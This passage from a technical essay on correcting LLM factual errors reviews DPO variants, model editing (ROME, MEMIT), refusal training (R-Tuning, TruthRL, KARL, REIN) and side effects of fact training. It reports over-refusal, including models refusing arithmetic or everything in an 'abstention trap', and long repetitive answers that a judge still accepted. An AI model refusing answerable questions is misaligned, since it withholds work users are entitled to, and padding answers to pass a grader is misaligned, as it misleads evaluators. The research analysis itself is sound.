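The inverted pairs need the right weight. Let p be the share of pairs with a wrong negative, and suppose that the difference in style exerts the same push, S, in every pair. The pairs with wrong negatives then contribute p · S on average. The inverted pairs push the other way and contribute −w · (1 − p) · S, where w is their weight. The two cancel when

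p · S − w · (1 − p) · S = 0, so w = p/(1 − p)

For QuALITY, p is about 0.33, so w is 0.33/0.67, or about 0.49. The table counts the pushes in 100 such pairs, treating each wrong negative as one unit of push towards the right fact.

| Method | Push towards the right facts | Push towards the gold style |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 33 | 100 |
| DPO on the 33 pairs with wrong negatives | 33 | 33 |
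| Inverting the other 67 with a weight of 0.49 | 33 | 33 − 67 × 0.49 ≈ 0 |

This cancellation holds for the first training step, averaged over all the pairs, and only if the style difference is about the same in both groups. It also depends on the judge. When GPT-5 mini compared the answers without seeing the source text, it judged only about 11% of the negatives wrong, which would make the weight 0.12, and nobody checked its judgments by hand.

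The inversion also taught the model not to stop, because it lowered the probability of many gold answers, all of which end with the same pattern and a marker that stops generation. In early runs, the model repeated the same sentence up to the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara removed the end marker from the loss and added a penalty that applies when a correct negative becomes less likely than it was in the reference model.

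### A modest gain on the reading test

The models answered the 4,609 QuALITY questions from memory. CPT had raised accuracy from 41.2% to 56.2%. DPO in its original settings, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, then lowered it to 52.8% at best, while style-debiased DPO raised it to 59.2%. Those two figures come from different learning rates, so the table compares the methods at equal rates, giving the best score during training and the final score.

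| Learning rate | DPO: best / end (%) | Style-debiased DPO: best / end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 / 47.0 | 56.6 / 50.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.0 / 54.6 | 59.2 / 58.0 |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5 / 56.3 | 58.0 / 57.2 |

Style-debiased DPO is better at every rate, but about half of the gap between 52.8% and 59.2% comes from the gentler training. Both methods lose accuracy when training goes on too long.

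With the true negatives discarded, DPO on the remaining pairs at the middle learning rate reached only 56.1% accuracy, about the same as before DPO. Yamamoto and Kawahara also report that removing the inversion from their own method lowers accuracy from 59.2% to 55.8%, but the 55.8% comes from the highest learning rate. At that rate, the full method reached only 56.6%, so the inversion added 0.8 percentage points.

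The gain also varies with the random seed, which here changes only the training run, not the data. Three runs had best scores of 59.2%, 59.9% and 56.6%, an average of 58.6% with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test questions to choose the best point in each run. At the end of training, the runs scored 58.0%, 55.8% and 56.7%. Their average of 56.8% is only 0.6 points above the model's score before preference training, and one run fell below that score.

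Style-debiased DPO also made the answers much longer. It changed the model's style more than DPO did, although it was meant to cancel differences in style. Answers averaged 28 words after CPT and 15 after DPO at the middle rate, but 200 at the best point of style-debiased DPO and 382 at the end. By then, 14% of the answers reached the length limit, usually because the model chose an option and then repeated a sentence. These answers were correct less often than the others.

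The extra length may explain much of the gain. In one example, the model had to say why a character named Baxter couldn't use his own bathroom. After CPT alone and after DPO, it simply chose "It was out of order" in all eight samples. After style-debiased DPO, it first wrote an account of the story, in which the captain keeps the bathroom locked so that Baxter can't leave the ship, and then chose the correct answer, that Baxter was trying to sneak off. Writing before answering also helped the models tested by Calderon and colleagues recall stored facts.

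The style-debiased model reliably answered 443 questions that the other two got wrong, but the opposite was true for 303. When it was wrong, it usually gave a coherent but false version of the story, as confidently as when it was right. A useful comparison would be to have the CPT model write out what it recalls before choosing an answer. The test prompt included this instruction, but the model mostly didn't follow it.

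### Old and new facts side by side

A correction should replace a false answer, but an outdated answer is still true of its own period. A model that learns of a new president should still be able to name the previous one. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the AToKE benchmark to test this. It contains 8,820 sequences of dated facts, most of them from a database based on Wikipedia. For instance, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976. The benchmark tests both the old and the new fact, using questions that contain either the dates or words such as "previous".

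Yamamoto and Kawahara wrote four sentences for each case, covering facts with and without dates. They paraphrased each sentence ten times and made a question from every version. After continued pretraining on this material, they trained on 387,287 pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, 85% of the negatives were correct and differed from the gold answer only in style. The weight for inverted pairs was therefore 0.148/0.852, or about 0.17.

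They repeated the experiment with two other models. Accuracy is the average over the four kinds of question.

| Model | Negatives that were wrong (%) | CPT only (%) | Then DPO (%) | Then style-debiased DPO (%) | Average words per answer, style-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 84.4 | 48.5 | 89.0 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8 | 88.5 | 73.8 | 98.2 | 272 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4 | 68.4 | 67.3 | 91.6 | 10 |

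DPO did the most harm where the fewest negatives were wrong, as the explanation predicts. But true negatives do not explain all of the harm. Almost three-quarters of Gemma's negatives were wrong, so the basic recipe should have worked, yet DPO still slightly lowered accuracy. All of Gemma's negatives were longer than the gold answers, so DPO may have learned mainly from the difference in length. The style-debiased loss also leaves out the end marker and includes the penalty that protects correct answers, so the inversion may not be the only cause of the improvement.

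Llama's 98.2% accuracy includes many long, repetitive answers. Its median answer was 10 words long, but 18.4% of its answers exceeded 1,000 words. In a sample of these, 95% of the sentences repeated one or two others. In one answer, the model wrote 113 times that a footballer had played for Hungary. The judge accepted 98.8% of the long answers because they contained the right fact. Counting all the long answers as failures would lower accuracy to about 80%, which is below the 88.5% after CPT alone. Cutting off the repetition would make most of them usable, so the fault is more in the model's writing than in its recall.

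The other two models give cleaner evidence. Their answers averaged 33 and 10 words, so very few can be runaway answers, and their accuracy rose by 5 and 23 points. Qwen still lost some of what it had learned. On questions about the new fact with its dates, it gained 725 correct answers and lost 1,001. In 72% of the losses, it gave the answer to a different case, such as another player's club.

As with PretrainRL, the test covers facts from training. The CPT text and the preference pairs both contained the old and new facts, and the test questions used the same templates. About 3.5% of the test questions matched a training question word for word, but excluding these changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Each AToKE result comes from a single run.

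The facts were mostly new to Llama, which gave the new fact for a stated period in only 3.8% of cases before training. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, by contrast, Qwen-2.5-7B could already answer 60.8% of the two-step questions about supposedly new facts.

### Writing a fact directly into the parameters

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) changes a fact by calculating new parameters for one layer instead of training on pairs. Meng, Bau and colleagues (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022) looked for where a model recalls facts by running it on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", then restored one internal vector at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single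 middle-layer vector at the last word of the subject recovered 8.7 points.

ROME therefore treats part of a middle layer as a store that maps keys to values. The key k is the vector for the subject, averaged over several contexts. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the method searches for a value v that makes "Paris" likely. A KL penalty keeps the model's idea of what the Space Needle is from changing. The method then replaces the layer's matrix W with

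W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and using it keeps the change to other stored facts as small as possible. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers to edit many facts at once.

Yin and colleagues tested both methods on AToKE with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They also developed METO, which uses an existing editing method to write both the old and the new fact into the model with their dates, and trains the model to predict the dates. The table shows their results beside those for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column again averages all four kinds of question.

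| Method | Model | New fact, dates given (%) | Old fact, dates given (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J | 100.0 | 2.4 | 46.4 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.7 | 2.2 | 44.6 |
| ROME with METO | GPT-J | 100.0 | 20.3 | 53.8 |
| MEMIT with METO | GPT-J | 86.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| CPT only | Llama 3.1 | 90.5 | 78.2 | 88.5 |
| CPT, then DPO | Llama 3.1 | 60.8 | 82.3 | 73.8 |
| CPT, then style-debiased DPO | Llama 3.1 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 98.2 |

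ROME and MEMIT write the new fact almost perfectly but nearly always lose the old one, and the way ROME works suggests why. In the question "Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?", the dates come after the subject. The model reads from left to right, so its vector at the end of "United States" is the same whatever dates follow. The edited layer therefore returns the same value for every period, and that value favours the new president. Only later layers could distinguish the periods, and a standard edit gives the model no example of the old fact to keep.

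The two halves of the table are not directly comparable. They use different base models, and Yin and colleagues do not explain how they scored the answers, while Yamamoto and Kawahara had a judge model read full replies. The training material differs even more, since a standard edit uses one statement of the new fact, whereas Llama was trained on dozens of sentences and questions about both the old and new facts. CPT alone already reached 78.2% on the old facts, so most of the advantage over editing comes from teaching both facts with their dates, and less comes from the contrast between answers. METO is a fairer comparison because it also writes both facts into the model, but it still uses far less text.

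The comparison also favours the editors by testing them on one edit at a time. After 100 successive edits to LLaMA-2-7B, Rozner and colleagues found that ROME's edits succeeded only 19% of the time and MEMIT's 36%, compared with 93% for KDPO. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also reports that performance on neighbouring facts steadily declines as edits accumulate.

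ROME and MEMIT date from 2022, and newer editors deal with time directly. *PRISM Edit* (2026), for example, optimizes one value vector jointly for several time periods, so the model's answer depends on the dates in the question.

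## Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Correcting a false answer requires a reliable gold answer and a model that can learn it. When either is missing, a refusal is the best answer available. Researchers train refusals with the same kind of contrast, using "I don't know" as the positive example for unknown facts and the negative example for known facts. Without known facts in the training data, a model could satisfy the training objective by refusing every question.

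### Sorting questions before training

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) started with SFT alone. The model answers each training question once. If its answer matches the gold answer, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" one. A single answer is a noisy test, since a question with a mastery of 0.6 goes into the uncertain set 40% of the time.

In the original version of R-Tuning, each training example kept the gold answer and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. This trained the model even on answers it did not know and did not teach it to withhold them. A variant replaces the gold answer with an expression of uncertainty. When later papers compare their methods with R-Tuning, the baseline is usually something like this variant.

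Zhang and colleagues ranked the trained model's answers by confidence and scored how well the ranking put right answers above wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons. The researchers also report higher accuracy on the questions the model answered, but a model can raise this accuracy just by refusing more of the hard ones.

Cheng and colleagues added a contrastive stage using DPO. They first ran SFT on half of their TriviaQA questions, with one of the model's own correct answers as the target for known questions and a fixed refusal for the rest. They then sampled the fine-tuned model's answers to the other half and built DPO pairs that ranked a correct answer above a refusal for known questions and a refusal above a false answer for unknown ones.

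After SFT, LLaMA-2-7B answered only 6.0% of the test questions falsely, but it wrongly refused another 19.2%. Only 45% of the questions counted as known, and the model refused about 43% of those. Preference training with DPO raised correct answers from 28.6% to 39.3%. If both models were right equally often when they attempted unknown questions, the main results imply that wrong refusals fell to about 11% and false answers rose to about 11%.

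The labels also have to be made for the model being trained. Wrong refusals rose to 27.7% when Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA on labels made for Mistral-7B, and to 36.4% with labels made for Baichuan2-7B. Both sets contained more refusals than LLaMA's own, so the mismatch may explain only part of the increase.

### Labels that go out of date

Even labels based on a model's own answers reflect only what it knew before training. Suppose a model never names Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District, so the dataset gives a refusal as the target. Training on other capitals may then improve the model's recall, and Punta Gorda begins to appear among its samples. Because the target is still a refusal, further training makes the right answer less likely again. If the model instead forgets a fact that the dataset marks as known, training pushes it to answer anyway.

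Training can greatly change what a model answers. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers only. The model then answered 56.3% of Natural Questions outside the training set correctly, up from 38.7%. It probably already partly knew the answers to many of the questions it newly got right, but a strict cut-off, such as requiring ten correct answers out of ten, would have marked those questions for refusal.

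### What a wrong answer costs

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels by assigning a reward to each outcome, so that the model learns when answering is better than refusing. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is greater than 0, the reward for refusing, only if p is above one half.

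If a wrong answer costs c instead, answering pays when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, so p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 3, the threshold is 3/4. At p = 0.7, answering scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so the model should refuse. At p = 0.8, answering scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, so the model should answer. If a refusal scores r instead of 0, the threshold becomes (c + r)/(1 + c).

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r while keeping c at 1. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options, plus "I don't know". The table gives the percentages of correct answers, refusals and false answers.

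| Reward for refusing | Threshold | Granite, 2 billion parameters: correct / refused / false | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters: correct / refused / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so when the reward for refusing is −0.5, refusing scores no better than guessing, and neither model refuses. Qwen refuses steadily more often as the threshold rises. Granite refuses everything at a reward of 0.3, although it had answered 45% of the questions correctly before training and was probably right more than 65% of the time on some of them. Training therefore does not always find the best policy, which the threshold describes. The test had only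 about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Comparing answers within a group

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use the rewards 1, 0 and −1 with GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question by computing its advantage:

A = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a group of eight contains one correct answer, five false ones and two refusals, the mean reward is −0.5, so the refusals are above average and become more likely. With five correct answers, one false one and two refusals, the mean is 0.5 and the refusals become less likely. TruthRL needs no separate estimate of the model's knowledge, because each new group shows whether the current model is right more often than wrong.

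They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG, Natural Questions and two other sets whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives average percentages for tests without retrieved documents. The R-Tuning row uses fixed labels, with a refusal as the target for each question where all 256 sampled answers were wrong.

| Training | Correct | Refused | False |
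|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 |
| SFT | 24.8 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 |
| GRPO, refusals count as wrong | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 |

Models trained with R-Tuning and TruthRL refused about equally often, but the TruthRL model answered 11 percentage points more questions correctly, so it was much better at choosing which questions to refuse. It still gave slightly fewer correct answers than the untrained model, but with retrieved documents, TruthRL raised correct answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut false ones from 54.1% to 18.8%.

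The R-Tuning model also refused questions that didn't test factual knowledge. It refused 91.3% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%. The untrained model solved 83.0%, and the TruthRL model solved 84.6%.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether fixed labels would help TruthRL. For questions labeled as out of reach, refusals earned 1 and all other answers −1. In a group with only refusals and false answers, the labels have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as without them. They matter only once the model has started to answer the question correctly, and then they penalize the correct answers. With retrieved documents, adding the labels lowered correct answers from 44.4% to 42.1% and left false ones almost unchanged. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it fits the idea that the labels had gone out of date.

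Fresh training data helped DPO too, though not reliably. When the model was given documents, DPO on fixed pairs left 51.1% of answers false. Making new pairs from the current model after each round reduced this to 31.7% by the third round, with about as many correct answers as TruthRL. A fourth round raised the share of false answers to 42.8%.

The method depends heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues used a simple rule instead of a language model to judge the answers, the trained model refused about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. The rule probably marked many correct answers as false because of their wording, which would have made refusal the safest choice.

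### How refusal can take over

Gao and colleagues found that the same three-way reward can make a model refuse too early. At the start of training, most of the groups that affect refusal contain only false answers and refusals, so a refusal always earns more than the average reward. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, it also starts refusing questions it could have learned to answer. If every sample becomes a refusal, all rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". With the smallest batch size they tried, 64, Llama soon refused everything.

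Lowering the reward for refusal would not remove this pressure. In a group with two refusals and six false answers, each refusal has an advantage of 1.73 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the difference in reward.

The KARL method changes both the reward and the order of training. If a group of responses to a question contains at least one correct answer, KARL treats the question as answerable and gives correct answers 1 and everything else −1. If the group contains none, refusals earn 1 and false answers −1. In the first stage, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use one that credits only correct answers, so refusals have no advantage over errors. The second stage uses the new reward for all questions.

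They trained on Natural Questions. The table shows Llama's results in percent, with the three-way reward standing for TruthRL.

| Training | Natural Questions: correct / refused / false | TriviaQA: correct / refused / false |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 0.0 / 23.2 |
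| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 |

On Natural Questions, a model trained with KARL gives more correct answers than the untrained model and less than a third as many false ones. With Llama, KARL gives 7.8 points more correct answers than the three-way reward but also 5.2 points more false ones, so it is the better choice if the penalty for a false answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. With Qwen2.5-7B, it gives 14.4 points more correct answers and 19.1 points more false ones, which lowers that threshold to about 0.75. If correct and false answers are weighted equally, as in the three-way reward, KARL scores higher than the three-way reward with Llama and lower with Qwen.

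The order of training seems to matter more than the new reward. Llama trained with the new reward alone gave 36.0% correct answers, 50.0% refusals and 14.0% false answers, close to the results of the three-way reward. This makes sense because the two rewards produce identical advantages in groups without a correct answer, which are the groups that cause the trap. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model failed in the opposite way and never refused. The second stage could not bring refusals back because GRPO can reinforce only responses that appear among the samples.

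### Checking a draft first

A model can also fail on a question because it made a reasoning error, and it might succeed on another attempt. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write its reasoning, judge whether its draft answer is reliable, and then either answer or refuse. One reward is for judging the draft correctly. Another uses 16 samples from the current model, penalizing refusal if at least one sample's final answer is correct and rewarding it if none is.

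The threshold of one correct answer in 16 is low, and a question with a mastery of 0.1 meets it 81% of the time. If the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the paper's weights give 12 to a correct answer, 0 to a false one and −4 to a refusal, excluding the rewards for format and for judging the draft. For such a question, REIN ranks a refusal below an error, the reverse of TruthRL's ranking.

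Training used only GSM8K. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts. Refusals here include a few answers in an unusable format.

| Training | GSM8K: correct / refused / false | StrategyQA: correct / refused / false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 / 0.0 / 20.9 | 64.3 / 0.0 / 35.7 |
| None, prompted to refuse | 78.9 / 9.1 / 12.0 | 60.2 / 18.0 / 21.8 |
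| R-Tuning | 68.8 / 18.3 / 12.9 | 57.5 / 10.6 / 31.9 |
| TruthRL | 80.6 / 7.3 / 12.1 | 62.7 / 7.4 / 29.9 |
| REIN | 85.0 / 6.2 / 8.8 | 69.2 / 9.2 / 21.6 |

REIN has the most correct and the fewest false answers on both tests. The extra correct answers on GSM8K come mostly from ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached 84.6% correct without rewards for refusing or judging drafts. Adding those two rewards mainly turned false answers into refusals, reducing false answers from 15.2% to 8.8%.

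The paper's headline figure, a 58–72% reduction in hallucination, refers only to how often the model judges a wrong draft to be reliable. False final answers fell by about 47%, from 35.3% to 18.8%, averaged over two models and four tests.

Huang and colleagues checked the refusals by sampling 64 answers to each question. On StrategyQA, 80% of the refusals were on questions the model never got right, and it refused 69% of all such questions. But a model guessing "yes" or "no" at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts. The test therefore identifies only questions on which the model is consistently wrong, so it misses questions where the model has no idea and is guessing.

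### The case against refusal

One objection to all these methods is that a refusal hides an error without correcting it. The false association may remain in the parameters and reappear when someone words the question differently. A refusal can also hide a fact the model has stored but fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures cause most of GPT-5.2's errors, so teaching a strong model to refuse could mean losing many correct answers that other training might help it recall.

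On Natural Questions, KARL's Llama model had a correct-answer rate 13.6 points lower than the model trained only to be correct, and a false-answer rate 27.0 points lower. In net terms, about a third of its refusals replaced correct answers and two-thirds replaced false ones.

A refusal is more useful to a user than a falsehood. Someone who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere, and a program can respond by searching for documents, but a confident wrong answer gives the user no reason to check it. Wei and colleagues argue that in fields such as law and medicine, a model that answers fewer questions but refuses reliably deserves more trust than a more accurate one that often makes things up.

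I would put the reply in terms of cost.

Given KARL's trade-off between correct answers lost and false answers avoided, refusing is worthwhile when a false answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. That is clearly true for a question about the dose of a medicine, but perhaps not for one in a practice quiz. Huang and colleagues likewise say that where wrong answers do no harm, the better choice is a method in their comparison that never refuses. With Qwen2.5-7B, that method gets 74.1% of answers right, against 71.5% for REIN.

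The right level of caution depends on the use, so it helps if users can set it themselves. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on labels from all ten of their cut-offs, with a confidence level written into each prompt. Users can change that level to make the model answer more or fewer questions, without retraining it.

### Where leading models stand

The firm Artificial Analysis tests leading models with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark whose index rewards correct answers, penalizes false ones and scores refusals as zero. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many correct answers as false ones scores 0. The firm also reports each model's hallucination rate, which is the share of false answers among all its responses that weren't correct.

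This rate differs widely between models. In the firm's tests, it was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. The models differ in size, training data and much else, so these figures cannot show which training methods work best. The rate can also change quickly between versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

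A model that knows little can still have a low rate. On a leaderboard from September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 25 falsely and refuses 25. Its rate is 50%, because it gave false answers to 25 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it refused, the rate rises to 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, although it makes no new errors.

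The rate is therefore more informative alongside the share of correct answers. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an index of 43, one point below GPT-6 Astra's, the highest. If the index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions falsely and refused or only partly answered about 9%. With a penalty of 3 for each false answer, its score would be about 67 − 72 = −5, slightly below the zero that a model would get by refusing every question.

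## What else changes when facts are trained

Suppose training has corrected the model's answer to the Toledo question from Belmopan to Punta Gorda. The parameters that changed also produce the model's other answers, so a test of side effects has to cover more than this question. The table lists what it should include.

| What to test | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out facts | Who founded Science of Mind? | The model used to know the answer and now gets it wrong |
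| Facts about similar entities | What is the capital of Belize? | The model avoids "Belmopan", which is correct here |
| Facts that follow from the trained one | Is the capital of Toledo District on the coast? | The model still says no, because Belmopan is inland |
| General ability | A school arithmetic problem | The model gives a number without working it out |
| Answer style | Describe the districts of Belize in a paragraph | The model replies in two words |

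Each test needs the model's answers from before training as a baseline. Most studies run only some of these tests. For example, Spracklen and colleagues tracked coding scores, and Yamamoto and Kawahara tracked answer length.

### The price of new facts

Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage to held-out facts most carefully, though only for SFT. They used four types of question from EntityQuestions, which ask what country a place is in, what a place's capital is, and what the language and origin of a creative work are. The training set had 8,000 facts that the model knew well and 8,000 that it didn't know. The held-out facts were of the same four types, and the model knew them well before training. Most of the results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

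Under standard SFT, accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

They tried two ways to prevent it. In self-distillation, the model first trains on the known facts for one pass, and the researchers freeze a copy. Training then continues on all the facts with a penalty for moving away from that copy:

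L = L_SFT + λ · τ² · KL(copy ‖ model)

At each position in the training examples, the KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every word in the vocabulary, computed at temperature τ. Here λ was 1 and τ was 0.5. The other method trains only the attention layers, which pass information between words. It freezes the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately and seem to store many of the facts.

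| Training | New facts learned (%) | Held-out facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8 |
| Standard SFT | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 78.2 |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. That would suit teaching a format, but not correcting errors the model lacks the knowledge to fix. An appendix says that training the whole attention block does not protect old facts, but the paper's tables show that it does.

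Self-distillation may leave the new facts less secure than the table suggests. For a one-word answer whose logit can move freely, the two parts of the loss balance when the new answer has a probability of at least 0.5. If the frozen copy put all its probability on one other answer, they balance at about 0.63. At that probability, the model would give the new answer under greedy decoding, but it would still give another answer in more than a third of samples at a temperature of 1.

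Accuracy fell more on partly known facts, which consolidation is meant to strengthen, than on well-known ones. On held-out MaybeKnown questions, it fell from about 64% to 43% under standard SFT and to 58% with self-distillation. Training only on known facts was the safest option for well-known facts but the most harmful for barely known (WeaklyKnown) ones, lowering accuracy on them from about 16% to under 5%. Standard SFT left it at about 14%.

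The protection also worked on more ordinary data. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset that contains facts only incidentally. Held-out accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak under standard SFT, 1.7 points below with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The held-out set had only 229 questions, so the largest loss is about 17 questions.

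### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues used invented places to test why learning one fact might damage another. They joined pieces of real names, such as Bergamo and Pasadena, to make "Bergadena", and taught the model that Bergadena is in Greece. For comparison, they taught it the countries of places named with random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of the invented names with pieces of code.

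The model learned all the invented facts whatever the names looked like, but the damage to its knowledge of real places, such as Milan, depended on the names. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. The similarity is the average cosine similarity before training between the vectors for the invented names and those for real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost (points) |
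|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like, such as Bergadena | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the loss was 39 points for name-like places and between 0 and 4 for random codes. This counts against the explanation that the model ran out of capacity, because the codes would then have done as much damage as the names. It also counts against Gekhman and colleagues' suspicion that such training teaches a model to answer without knowledge, because the codes would have taught that habit too.

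The explanation, like ROME, treats the model's knowledge as a memory that links each subject's key k to an answer. A training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

Δs_y(old) = η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · [k_new · k_old]

Here u_y is the vector for answer y, u_a is the vector for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The change is the product of the learning rate η, how strongly the new fact pushes towards answer y, and the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Suppose the first two factors multiply to 0.5 for "Greece". Learning about Bergadena, whose key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, then raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by 0.35. Learning about a random code with an overlap of 0.1 raises it by 0.05.

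One such push rarely changes an answer, but the effects of thousands accumulate. The model stops giving Italy as Milan's country when another country's score exceeds Italy's. According to the analysis, this becomes more likely as the ratio m / (η√(S/d)) falls. The margin m is Italy's initial lead, d is the number of entries in a key, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with Milan.

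The formula is only a rough guide. With the measured similarities, S would be at least 0.45² × 1,000,000, or about 200,000, for a million random codes and about 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the codes did less damage. The measured similarities probably include a part that almost all texts share, which would make the codes look closer to cities than they are.

Self-distillation seems to work by preserving the order of the plausible answers. When the penalty covered only the frozen copy's 76 most likely words at each position, held-out accuracy fell by about 3 points. With 76 random words, it fell by about 10, as much as under standard SFT. Accuracy also fell by about 10 points when the penalty applied to changes in the parameters instead.

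### From SFT to contrastive losses

None of these experiments used negative examples, but key overlap should play the same role in contrastive training. For one-word answers, applying the same derivation to the first DPO step replaces u_a − ū with (β/2)(u⁺ − u⁻), where u⁺ and u⁻ are the vectors for the positive and negative answers, and leaves the overlap term unchanged. Training the model to prefer "Punta Gorda" over "Belmopan" for Toledo District would therefore also tend to lower the score of "Belmopan" for similar subjects, possibly including Belize, whose capital is Belmopan. SFT has this effect too, because ū includes the vector for the model's most probable wrong answer.

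The damage may be smaller when training consolidates partly known facts. These experiments taught a model thousands of unknown facts, which should require a larger change. They also do not show that DPO's reference model protects other facts as self-distillation does. Kaplan and colleagues compare their penalty to the KL penalty in preference training, but the DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair, while self-distillation constrains the probability of every word the model could write at each position.

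*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a little direct evidence on DPO, from a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. DPO barely changed the model's knowledge scores on an in-house test. But when the researchers used human-written refusals as positive examples, the model refused too often and forgot much of what it had learned. Refusals written by the model itself did not have these effects. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

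### Training on false answers

The best measurements for contrastive losses come from a study of unlearning, *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026). Ye, Wang and colleagues made models forget what they knew about 200 public figures, such as Stephen King. Some methods suppressed the true facts or replaced them with refusals. Others replaced them with invented facts, which is called counterfactual training.

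The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The last column is the score on HaluEval, a general hallucination test where higher is better.

| Training | Facts to forget | Other facts | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.1 | 70.8 |
| NPO | 35.1 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
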